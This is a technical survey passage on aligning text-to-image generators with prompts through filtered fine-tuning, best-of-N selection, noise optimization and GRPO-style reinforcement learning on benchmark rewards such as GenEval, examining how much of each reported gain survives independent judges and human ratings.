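The full method also combines ImageReward and PickScore, and for some prompts it subtracts a penalty when they disagree. Much of the improvement comes from this combination. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764. Adding GPT-4's alternatives raised it to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Random alternatives lowered it to 0.641, so the choice of alternatives matters a lot.

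Kim and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the benchmark's prompts, using TextNorm, ImageReward or PickScore as the reward, and three people compared the results. When the researchers fine-tuned on each reward model's top 10 of 100 pictures, the version tuned with TextNorm got about twice as many wins for matching the prompt, with similar image quality. With DDPO, its advantage in matching was larger, but the pictures looked worse.

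Kim and colleagues suspect that this happened because the people who labeled TIA2 mainly judged how well images matched the prompt, and because DDPO is a stronger optimizer. People could therefore see the gain in faithfulness, but it came with some loss of quality. The gain may also be smaller on new prompts, since the researchers had tuned TextNorm's settings on the same benchmark.

### Fine-tuning on filtered pictures

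Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSync*, used a VQA-based score as a filter instead of a reward to maximize. One round of their method has four steps:

1. The generator draws eight pictures for each of 28,250 prompts written by the language model PaLM 2.
2. The VQA model BLIP-2 answers questions about each picture, as in TIFA, and another model, VILA, rates its beauty.
3. The program keeps pictures with more than 90% of the answers right and a beauty score above 0.6. If several pictures for a prompt pass, it keeps only the most beautiful.
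4. The generator trains on the pictures that remain, as it would on ordinary captioned images.

More than a quarter of the prompts had a picture that passed in the first round. After three rounds, further gains were small.

Choosing by beauty among the pictures that pass a faithfulness threshold puts less pressure on the VQA model than DDPO would, because a higher faithfulness score gives a picture no advantage once it has passed. The generator also trains only on pictures it can already draw, so the method does little for prompts on which all eight attempts fail.

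Sun and colleagues checked SDXL's gain with a second VQA model, PaLI, and with human raters on the DSG test, whose 1,060 prompts were not part of training. Three raters answered about eight questions for each picture.

| Test | Who answered | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | BLIP-2, also used in training | 83.5 | 85.2 | 1.7 |
| TIFA | PaLI | 90.1 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| DSG | PaLI | 83.4 | 86.3 | 2.9 |
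| DSG | People | 70.9 | 74.3 | 3.4 |

On TIFA, the gain was just as large when a different judge scored the images. On DSG, human ratings improved slightly more than PaLI's scores did. PaLI's scores were about 12 points too high both before and after training, so they were much more accurate for the improvement than for the absolute level of faithfulness. VILA's beauty score also rose, from 60.9 to 64.3, but this is weaker evidence because VILA was also used to choose the training images.

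Sun and colleagues asked raters in the human study about individual elements because raters in an earlier trial had often disagreed when asked simply which picture matched the prompt better.

The filtering method raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's TIFA score from 76.6 to 77.6 and its DSG score from 72.0 to 73.2. Models tuned with DPOK and DDPO stayed within 0.2 points of the original on TIFA and fell to 70.3 and 70.0 on DSG. This doesn't prove that filtering is better than reinforcement learning in general, because the original DPOK and DDPO experiments used far fewer prompts and mostly other rewards. The filtering method also trained on prompts that PaLM 2 had written in the same categories that TIFA tests.

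## 2023–2026: choosing the best of many images, and how much of the gain is real

*DreamSync* used its judges to choose training images. Best-of-N selection instead leaves the generator unchanged and shows the user only the highest-scoring of N images, as OpenAI did with CLIP and the first DALL-E. This limits how far a judge's errors can shift the results from what the generator normally produces.

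### How far selection can go

Let p(x) be the probability that the generator draws picture x, and F(x) the share of its pictures that the judge scores lower than x. For x to win, one of the N draws must be x and all the others must score lower. If there are no ties, the probability that x wins is

N × F(x)^(N−1) × p(x)

Since F(x) is at most 1, selection can make a picture at most N times as likely as before. A picture that turns up once in a million draws will win at most about once in 500 prompts, even with 2,048 candidates. The KL divergence from the original generator is the average of log(N × F^(N−1)) over the winners. Their average log F is −1/N, which gives the same formula that Gao and colleagues used for language models:

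KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of n images shifts the output distribution away from the generator's original one by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. This limit is 1.4 for ten candidates and 6.6 for 2,048, and ties between candidates' scores only make the divergence smaller. Training has no such limit unless developers add one.

This limit excludes very unusual pictures, but not common errors. Suppose a pass/fail judge accepts 90% of correct pictures and 5% of wrong ones. The program keeps a picture that the judge accepts, or a random one if the judge rejects them all. The table shows how often the final picture passes and how often it is correct, for an easy prompt (one in five pictures is correct) and a hard one (one in fifty).

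| N | Easy: passes | Easy: correct | Hard: passes | Hard: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| 4 | 63% | 52% | 24% | 7% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 50% | 14% |
| 32 | 100% | 82% | 89% | 24% |
| 100 | 100% | 82% | 100% | 27% |

Out of 1,000 pictures for the hard prompt, 20 are correct, and the judge accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 wrong ones. So only 18 of the 67 accepted pictures, or 27%, are correct, and drawing more pictures doesn't change that proportion. For the easy prompt, the same calculation gives 180 correct pictures out of 220 accepted, or 82%. Selection helps a great deal for both prompts, but the judge's score goes to 100% for both.

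On the hard prompt, a stricter judge that accepted 60% of correct pictures and 1% of wrong ones would raise the limit from 27% to 55%. Reaching that limit would take more candidates.

The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent and that the judge's errors are random, with the same rates for every prompt. Neither assumption is quite true. A generator that gets one picture in five right on average may always succeed on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, in which case selection gains nothing. A judge may also misread a prompt and make the same mistake on every candidate.

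Repeated errors can do more damage when the judge gives a graded score. Suppose one picture in a hundred is wrong in a way that the judge scores above any correct picture, such as five turtles with the word "six" written beside them. The chance of at least one such picture is 10% among 10 candidates, 63% among 100 and over 99% among 512. Whenever one appears, a wrong picture gets the top score, so beyond some point more candidates make the results worse.

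### Gains that people rated

*GenAI-Bench* (2024), from the developers of VQAScore, used DALL-E 3 and SDXL to generate nine images each for every one of 800 prompts written by professional designers. Three annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the average human rating of the images each score would have picked from each set of nine.

| Chosen by | DALL-E 3 | SDXL |
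|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| CLIPScore | 4.01 | 3.37 |
| ImageReward | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| PickScore | 4.09 | 3.47 |
| DSG | 4.12 | 3.39 |
| VQAScore | 4.25 | 3.56 |
| The human ratings | 4.61 | 3.95 |

VQAScore achieved about 40% of the gain in the last row. Its real share is probably higher, because the last row uses the same ratings to choose and grade the images, so ratings that are high by chance inflate that row's gain.

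CLIPScore was no better than chance at choosing among DALL-E 3 images. On the harder prompts, which involve skills such as counting, comparison and negation, its picks averaged 3.79 from three images and 3.73 from nine, against 3.77 for chance. A drop that small may be noise, though repeated errors would produce the same pattern. VQAScore's picks improved from 3.92 to 4.05 on those prompts. Nine candidates is still a mild test, because a much larger search would have more chances to run into VQAScore's errors. *GenAI-Bench* reports that VQAScore miscounts large groups, misses small details and can interpret "two shoes" as two pairs.

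No single score selects well for every kind of prompt. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores with human ratings of 2,400 images. VQAScore had the highest rank correlation for left-right and up-down positions (0.53, against 0.31 for TIFA), while TIFA had the highest for counts (0.53, against 0.47 for VQAScore). VQA-based scores also cluster near their maximum, so they separate good candidates poorly. For example, if four of ten images pass every TIFA question, all four get the same score, and TIFA can't be used to choose among them.

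Karthik, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, asked 68 volunteers which of two pictures was more faithful to the prompt. One was the picture that TIFA or ImageReward scored highest out of ten from Stable Diffusion. The other came from one of several methods that change how Stable Diffusion uses the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, people chose ImageReward's pick about three times as often as pictures from either Composable Diffusion or Structure Diffusion, and 2.3 times as often as pictures from an automated version of Attend-and-Excite.

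The last comparison is the most informative, because Attend-and-Excite scored higher than plain Stable Diffusion on automatic metrics, while the other two methods scored lower. But none of the 5,093 choices involved a plain, unselected picture, so the study doesn't directly measure how much selection adds. People preferred ImageReward's picks to TIFA's about 1.5 times as often as the reverse.

### Gains that another model graded

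Karthik and colleagues also used each of their two metrics, ImageReward and TIFA, to score images chosen with the other. On 1,011 varied prompts, choosing with ImageReward raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's TIFA score from 71.6% to just over 80%, while choosing with TIFA raised its ImageReward score from −0.22 to 0.32. Choosing with CLIPScore raised the TIFA score only to 72.9%. ImageReward and TIFA are not fully independent, since both can rely on BLIP.

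In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) scored each set of selected images with several judges, which shows how much of a gain appears only in the scores of the judge used for selection. FLUX.1-dev generated about 96 images for each of 200 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used for selection, graded the selected images from 0 to 100 on faithfulness and four other qualities, such as originality. Italics mark scores from a judge used for selection.

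| Chosen by | Beauty predictor | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Beauty predictor | *6.38* | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | *0.82* | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | *1.58* | 87.09 |
| All three | *6.06* | *0.77* | *1.41* | 88.18 |

The ImageReward score rose by 0.61 when ImageReward selected the images and by 0.25 when CLIPScore did. Part of that difference is legitimate because the two metrics measure partly different things. A study that reported only the italic figures would still overstate the improvement that other evaluators detect.

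Choosing pictures by either the beauty predictor or CLIPScore slightly lowered their score on the other. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, using "verifier" to mean the judge. Gemini's grade rose in every row of the table, so it showed no overall harm from choosing among 96 pictures, but no people rated the results.

The damage was clearer in a simpler experiment, where the generator drew ImageNet categories instead of following written prompts. Ma and colleagues kept the pictures that a CLIP or DINO classifier scored highest for the right category. The pictures became easier to recognize but less varied, a loss that a user who sees one picture at a time might never notice. The variety kept shrinking as the number of candidates grew.

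As a remedy, they tried a local search, which starts from one random noise pattern, tries a few similar ones, moves to the best and repeats. They expected it to overfit less because it stays near its starting point. On the 200 written prompts, local search with ImageReward raised that score less (to 1.50 instead of 1.58), but Gemini's grade was also lower (86.22 instead of 87.09), so staying near the starting point had no visible benefit there.

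The limit of N times also does not apply to a search in which each round builds on the last. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that images found by search could serve as adversarial examples against the judge.

### A selector trained on the benchmark's verdicts

In *SANA 1.5*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised their generator's GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96 by generating 2,048 images for each prompt and selecting among them. They had first tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as selectors, but both gave inconsistent ratings from one run to the next and favored whichever image was presented first.

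So they trained their own selector from NVILA-2B, a small vision-language model. They used FLUX-schnell to generate 160 images for each of 15,654 GenEval-style prompts, about 2.5 million in all. GenEval's program labeled each image as correct or incorrect, and they trained NVILA to predict the label. The selector compares images two at a time. It prefers an image it judges correct to one it judges incorrect, and uses its confidence to break ties.

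Xie and colleagues kept GenEval's own prompts out of this training and used a different generator for the images. But a model that learns to predict GenEval's results also learns its regular mistakes, such as miscounting apples that touch. The 0.96 is therefore close to a case of selecting and grading images with the same metric, even though a different program did each.

The same method raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older generator, from 0.42 to 0.87, which is higher than the new generator scored without selection. On prompts about position, its score rose from 0.04 to 0.75. As with the hard prompt in the worked example, if 4 pictures in 100 pass and 2 of those pass by mistake, about half of the winners that pass will be wrong, however many candidates there are. GenEval is strict about position, so the real share of mistakes may be lower. Xie and colleagues evaluated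 their generators only with automatic scores, which can't show what the real share is.

The new generator had itself been trained on 144,291 pictures that GenEval's program had accepted. This training raised its GenEval score from 0.72 to 0.81, but its score on DPG-Bench, another test of prompt following, fell from 85.0 to 84.7, so the improvement seems fairly specific to GenEval. By Xie and colleagues' figures, choosing from 2,048 pictures takes about 2,400 times as much computation as generating one.

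### Prompts with many requirements

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) tested best-of-32 selection on GenEval and GenEval 2, with FLUX.2-Klein-9B as the generator and NVILA as the selector. Selection raised the score from 85.0% to 96.4% on GenEval, but only from 34.2% to 41.6% on GenEval 2, whose prompts have three to ten atoms. If the selector was the version that Xie and colleagues had trained on GenEval's labels, that training may explain part of the difference. *EPIC* doesn't specify the version.

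The number of atoms also matters. GenEval 2 scores each prompt by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a VQA model gives to the right answers, so one badly failed atom lowers the whole score.

| Atoms in the prompt | One picture | Best of 32 | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 75.7% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 52.1% | 78.6% |
| 7 | 23.2% | 28.1% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 17.2% | 16.5% | 48.4% |
| All prompts | 34.2% | 41.6% | 71.5% |

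Selection gained nothing for prompts with ten atoms. Few if any of the 32 images are likely to match the whole prompt, and a selector that gives each image one overall score has to distinguish those from many near misses.

Mun and colleagues' method, EPIC, turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements and checks each one separately, mostly with a detector and other specialized tools. If a picture fails on something local, such as a missing cup, an editing model tries to fix it. If the layout is wrong, EPIC generates a new picture from one of up to eight rewrites of the prompt. It stops when every check passes or after 32 pictures and edits, though on average it used only 13.6.

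Without editing, EPIC is a form of selection that stops early, and it still scored 64.0%, so about three quarters of its lead over best-of-32 doesn't depend on editing. Rewriting accounts for part of that share, since full EPIC scored 59.7% without it. Most of the remainder probably comes from the separate checks, which suggests that best-of-32 did poorly on long prompts partly because of its selector.

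In a repeat on 240 prompts, the grader was Qwen3-VL-32B, which EPIC also uses to read prompts and check actions. To see how much the specialized tools mattered, Mun and colleagues ran a version of EPIC in the main test with Qwen3-VL-32B doing all the checking. If EPIC's gain came mainly from sharing a judge with its grader, this should have raised the score, but the score fell to 63.7%. This version also stopped much sooner, after 5.75 pictures and edits on average, which may have affected the score.

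People saw a much smaller difference on a different set of prompts. Twenty-five volunteers compared pictures for the 200 DrawBench prompts, which are more varied and natural than GenEval 2's. Counting ties as half, they judged EPIC's picture the better match to the prompt 54.1% of the time against a single picture and 49.0% of the time against the best of 32. Neither result was statistically significant, although EPIC had raised the VQAScore on these prompts from 0.856 to 0.896. The volunteers did not rate any GenEval 2 pictures, so it is unknown how much of the 37-point gain on that benchmark people would see.

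### Adjusting the noise by gradient

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, replace the search through many random starting noises with gradient steps on a single one. The generator's weights stay fixed. They use generators that draw a picture in one step, so the gradient has only one step to pass back through. Each update is

ε ← ε + η × ∇[K(ε) + Σᵢ λᵢ × Rᵢ(picture from ε)]

where ε is the noise, η the step size and Rᵢ the score from judge i, with weight λᵢ. The four judges are ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore. The term K keeps the noise at a normal length:

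K(ε) = (d − 1) × log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

For noise made of d numbers, K is largest when the length ‖ε‖ is √(d − 1), which is about the length of ordinary random noise. After 50 updates, the program keeps the highest-scoring image it has generated.

Fifty updates can optimize the noise much further than choosing among 50 random candidates. K restricts only the length of the noise, and noise of normal length can still have a pattern that random sampling would practically never produce. Eyring and colleagues rely on the small number of updates, the fixed generator and the mix of judges to prevent reward hacking. They write that the noise with the highest possible reward would be undesirable because it might exploit the judges.

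The mix of judges made a large difference. On 50 prompts about color, optimizing CLIPScore alone raised CLIP similarity by 0.12 and a VQA model's color score by 9.7 points. Optimizing all four judges raised similarity by only 0.08 but the color score by 21.7 points. The color score may overstate the gain, because the VQA model is a version of BLIP and ImageReward, one of the four judges, is also built on BLIP. GenEval's counting check has less in common with the judges, and the generator SD-Turbo improved on it from 0.38 to 0.60. Its position score rose only from 0.07 to 0.12.

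People preferred the optimized pictures to SD-Turbo's originals 77% of the time, in a comparison that covered quality as well as faithfulness. The pictures also became more varied, as the average DINO-based similarity between pictures drawn from 50 starting noises fell from 0.77 to 0.71. Optimizing against a judge's gradient can therefore give real gains when it stops early, even without the guarantee that plain selection offers.

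### When to select instead of train

Selection is safer than training when the generator already gets a prompt right fairly often, the judge rarely accepts wrong images, and the number of candidates is modest. It leaves the generator unchanged, so other prompts are unaffected, and the judge can be changed without retraining. Selection fails on prompts the generator almost never gets right, because most of the images the judge accepts are likely to be wrong. Training or editing can at least produce something new for those prompts.

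The advantage also shrinks when developers train the generator on the winners and repeat the process, as *DreamSync* does and *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* suggests. One round of choosing from eight pictures can make a picture at most eight times as likely to appear. If the generator learns to reproduce its winners exactly, three such rounds can make a picture up to 512 times as likely.

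## 2025–2026: reinforcement learning on detector rewards reaches near-perfect GenEval scores

Xie and colleagues needed 2,048 candidates per prompt to reach 0.96 on GenEval. A few months later, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.95 without choosing among candidates. It used GenEval's own scoring program as the reward for reinforcement learning, so the generator learned to produce images that pass its checks. Many groups have since extended the method. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes "explosive growth" that has spread to video, speech and 3D generation.

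### Adding randomness to a flow model

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During its original training, a flow model sees mixtures of a real picture x₀ and random noise x₁:

xₜ = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

The network learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, which points from the picture toward the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction until t = 0. These steps involve no randomness, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture.

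Deterministic sampling is a problem for methods like DDPO, which raise the probability of the steps that produced a good image. Calculating that probability takes a lot of compute when the model is deterministic. Reinforcement learning also depends on trying different outputs, and here the starting noise is the only source of variety.

Liu and colleagues therefore replaced each step with a random one:

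new x = x − Δ × v − Δ × (σ² / 2t) × [x + (1 − t) × v] + σ × √Δ × z

Here Δ is the step size, z is fresh random noise and σ sets its strength. The part x − Δ × v is the ordinary step. Substituting the definitions of x and v reduces the expression in square brackets to x₁, so it is the model's estimate of the noise in the picture. Each step therefore removes a little more of the old noise than usual and adds some new noise.

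The two amounts balance. At time t, the noise in the picture has variance t². Removing the extra noise lowers this to about t² − σ²Δ, and the fresh noise adds σ²Δ back. A single picture now takes a random path, but at every stage each possible picture is as probable as it was in the original model, which is what it means for the two samplers to have the same marginals. This calculation treats the model's noise estimate as exact. Liu and colleagues prove the general result with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how steady motion and random noise change a distribution over time.

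The random and deterministic samplers produce matching pictures only when the steps are small. The pictures look the same with 40 steps, but with 10, colors shift and fine details blur. Liu and colleagues still trained with 10 steps because this made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. They tested with the usual 40, so the detector scored rougher pictures during training than in the test.

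In the text-rendering experiments, too little noise slowed learning, and far too much ruined the images, so the reward stayed at zero.

### From the detector's count to an update

The GRPO in the method's name stands for group relative policy optimization, an algorithm from the training of language models. For each prompt, the generator draws a group of pictures (24 in these experiments), and each picture gets an advantage:

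A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Some algorithms train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO saves memory by instead using the average reward of a group of images generated from the same prompt. DDPO had earlier normalized rewards for each prompt in much the same way.

As a benchmark, GenEval passes or fails each picture. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit in training. For prompts about number, the reward is

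1 − |generated − requested| / requested

where "generated" is the number of objects that the detector finds. On position and color prompts, a picture earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the position or color is also right. Partial credit helps most on hard prompts. If every picture in a group failed and got zero, all the advantages would be zero too, and the generator would learn nothing from the group.

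Suppose the prompt is "a photo of three apples" and the group has four pictures:

| Picture | Apples detected | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three apples, well apart | 3 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Three apples, two of them touching | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Four apples | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One apple | 1 | 0.33 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Training makes the steps that produced the top picture more probable and those that produced the single apple less probable. The picture with touching apples is also correct, but the detector put two apples in one box, so training favors it no more than the picture with four apples.

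Suppose training has worked, and a later group has three pictures of well-separated apples and one in which two apples touch. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.67. The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Training discourages the last picture, which is correct, more strongly than it discouraged the single apple before. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges whatever differences remain in the group. As the generator's real mistakes become rare, a growing share of what it learns can come from the detector's mistakes.

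For each denoising step, the generator then maximizes

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

averaged over all steps and pictures. As in DDPO, ρ is the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, and clipping it to within ε of 1 limits how far each round of updates can go. The KL penalty restrains the total distance from the original model.

The random sampler makes the penalty easy to compute. Each step draws from a bell curve, so

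KL = ‖μ_tuned − μ_original‖² / (2σ²Δ)

where the two μ are the average next pictures under the tuned and original models. The penalty grows with the square of the difference between the velocities that the two models predict. Liu and colleagues set its weight β to 0.04 for GenEval.

### From 63% to 95%

GenEval's own scripts generated the training prompts by filling templates with random objects, colors, numbers and positions. *PE-OPSD* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 50,000 prompts. Liu and colleagues gave more weight to the tasks that the original generator did worse on. Of every 17 prompts, 7 were about position and 5 were about counting. They left out single objects, which the generator already drew well.

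| GenEval task | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | After Flow-GRPO | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Colors | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Two objects in two colors | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Position improved the most, from 0.24 to 0.99. A detector can usually tell whether a dog is left or right of a chair, so most of that gain is probably real. The last few points are more doubtful, because GenEval rejects some correct pictures in which the objects' boxes overlap too much, and a generator can reach 0.99 only if it almost never draws such pictures. It may have learned to leave a clear gap between objects, which a user may not want.

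### The same score with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the KL penalty. They tested both versions on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts unrelated to GenEval's templates, using five automatic scores that were not used in training. The five include DeQA, a vision-language model that rates distortion and damaged texture, and UnifiedReward, a general judge of generated images.

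| Score | Original | Trained without KL | Trained with KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA image quality | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Beauty predictor | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 |

The versions trained with and without the penalty have the same GenEval score, but the one without it produces much worse images. With the penalty, image quality fell slightly and all three preference scores rose. Training to render text gave a similar result. Accuracy reached 0.93 without the penalty and 0.92 with it, while the DeQA quality score was 3.66 without it and 4.06 with it.

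The penalty probably reduces the reward so little because many pictures tie for GenEval's top reward, so the generator can stay close to its original, realistic style and still earn it. PickScore has no such ceiling. When Liu and colleagues trained on it, the penalty lowered the final score from 23.41 to 23.31. Quality held up even without the penalty, but different starting noises then gave nearly identical pictures.

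Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, since training with the penalty took longer but reached the same reward and preserved image quality. Gao and colleagues had found the two equivalent for language models, but the experiments measured different things. Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty improved the gold reward at a given distance from the original model, and their proxy was trained to predict that gold reward. DeQA measures image quality, which GenEval's reward does not, and staying near the original model can preserve that quality directly. Neither experiment shows that a penalty makes a detector's reward more accurate.

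Training without a penalty doesn't always do this much harm. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a GenEval score of 0.93 for FUDOKI, a different type of generator, trained without a penalty. Five automatic scores on DrawBench improved, and only predicted beauty fell, by a small amount. It is therefore hard to predict how much protection a generator needs. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts, and later work found further damage from this kind of training.

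### What the generator learned

A gain of 32 points could come from better drawing, familiarity with GenEval's prompts or adaptation to its detector. Liu and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training set, along with versions that only swap the order of two objects, but the remaining prompts are very close to the test. The counting template can produce only 240 prompts, because it combines 80 kinds of object with numbers from two to four. If "three apples" is in the test, the training set can still contain "two apples", "four apples" and "three cups".

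In a stricter test, the generator was trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on the other 20. Its score rose from 0.64 to 0.90, position rose from 0.26 to 0.84, and counting rose from 0.53 to 0.86, so the generator did not just memorize how to arrange particular objects. In another test, it was trained on two to four objects and had to draw five or six. Its accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, but more than half of the pictures still failed. Some of those failures may be detector errors, since with six objects the detector has more chances to miss one or to put two in a single box.

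Both tests score images with the same detector used in training. If the generator has learned to draw objects large, separate and easy to detect, it will also score higher on new objects. The tests show that the generator learned something general, but people might not see everything it learned as an improvement.

The best evidence against pure adaptation to the judge comes from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects, relations and scoring. Liu and colleagues ran it on the generator they had trained on GenEval prompts:

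| T2I-CompBench++ task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in the picture | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Counting | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

BLIP-VQA, a visual question answering model, scores color, shape and texture (*PromptSMC*, 2026). It is a different kind of judge from GenEval's detector, and the changes are small, with color up about 4 points, shape up 5 and texture down 1. GenEval's templates never mention shape or texture, so the gain on shape is unexpected and the slight loss on texture is not worrying.

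The position score nearly doubled, and position is also what the training emphasized most. This is good evidence that the generator follows words like "left" and "above" better, even on another benchmark. However, any automatic check of position has to locate the objects first, so it may favor clearly separated objects, as GenEval does. The counting score rose by 8 points on this benchmark and by 45 on GenEval. The scales differ too much to convert these gains into a percentage of real improvement, and Liu and colleagues did not ask people to check the pictures.

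A test of wording was less favorable. *PromptRL* reports GenEval scores before and after a language model, Qwen2.5-VL, rewrote the prompts:

| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 |

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) is another reinforcement-learning method for the same kind of generator. Rewriting the prompts helped the untrained generator but hurt both trained ones, much as it had hurt Janus-Pro. *PromptRL* calls this "prompt linguistic hacking" and concludes that the trained generators had memorized surface features of the prompts.

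GenEval's short, fixed phrasing seems to explain only part of Flow-GRPO's gain. Flow-GRPO led the untrained generator by 34 points on the original prompts and by 18 points on rewritten ones, so evidently about half of its lead depended on that phrasing. Real users rarely write "a photo of three apples", so the score on rewritten prompts is probably a better guide to the results they would get.

### Training the rewriter along with the generator

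*PromptRL* varies the prompts during training. A small language model rewrites each prompt, and the image generator, FLUX.1-dev, produces a group of eight images, two from the original prompt and six from rewrites. *PromptRL* computes all eight advantages together, then updates the generator using all eight images and the language model using the six from rewrites.

Rewriting prompts also makes the pictures more varied. Newer generators follow a prompt so consistently that their pictures of it look alike. In *PromptRL*'s examples, the CLIP similarity between pictures of the same prompt was 0.92 to 0.93 for FLUX.1-dev, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Similar pictures tend to earn similar rewards, which leaves GRPO with little difference to learn from. Rewriting lowered FLUX.1-dev's similarity to 0.84 or 0.85, and training reached Flow-GRPO's final level with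 about half as many pictures.

The trained pair scored 0.97 on GenEval, and the generator alone scored 0.94 on the original prompts. The second figure depends heavily on how many pictures in each group use the original prompt:

| Pictures from the original prompt, out of eight | GenEval score without rewriting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.92 |

Including one picture from the original prompt in the group was worse than including none. The language model soon learns to write prompts that suit the generator better, so a single picture from the original prompt repeatedly scores below the group's average and gets a negative advantage. With two such pictures, one can at least score higher than the other. The advantage measures only how a picture compares with its group, so the choice of group affects what the generator learns even when the judge stays the same.

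The 0.97 was measured with a rewriter trained together with this generator. It doesn't show how the generator would handle rewrites by another language model or by a person, a test on which Flow-GRPO had done badly. Because both models were trained on GenEval's verdicts, the reward could also push the rewriter as much as the generator toward pictures that the detector recognizes easily.

### GenEval as a test instead of a reward

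Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, *DanceGRPO*, at the same time as Flow-GRPO. They also made deterministic steps random and compared pictures within groups, but they gave all the pictures in a group the same starting noise, because different noises had led to reward hacking when they trained video generators. They left out the KL penalty after finding that it made little difference.

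Their rewards for pictures were HPS-v2.1, a score trained on human preferences, and CLIP similarity. They used GenEval only for testing. The results for the generator FLUX show what happened to faithfulness when GenEval was not the target:

| Training reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

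Training on preferences alone lowered GenEval by about 10 points and gave the pictures an unnatural, oily look. Adding CLIP to the reward restored faithfulness and made the pictures more realistic. Xue and colleagues normalized each reward before adding them because the scores use different scales. On the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.4, preference training alone raised GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521, and adding CLIP made no further difference. Training on a preference score can evidently help a weak generator draw the requested objects, but push a better one toward style at the expense of content.

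FLUX's best gain on GenEval was under 3 points, compared with 32 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium when GenEval supplied the reward. The gap is partly because CLIP measures counting and position poorly, so training on CLIP scores could not have improved those skills much. The generators and training prompts also differed. Still, a GenEval score means something different for a generator trained on GenEval rewards than for one that wasn't.

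### Scores in 2026

By 2026, scores of 0.94 and above had become routine for generators trained on this reward. *STAR* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has the highest score in the table below. It kept Flow-GRPO's reward but distributed it differently across the picture. Flow-GRPO applies a picture's advantage equally to every region. *STAR* uses the generator's own attention maps, which show how strongly each region responds to each word of the prompt, and gives larger updates to the regions that respond most. In a picture of three apples on a table, the apples would get a larger update than the wall behind them. This method raised the score for two objects in two colors from 0.86 to 0.94.

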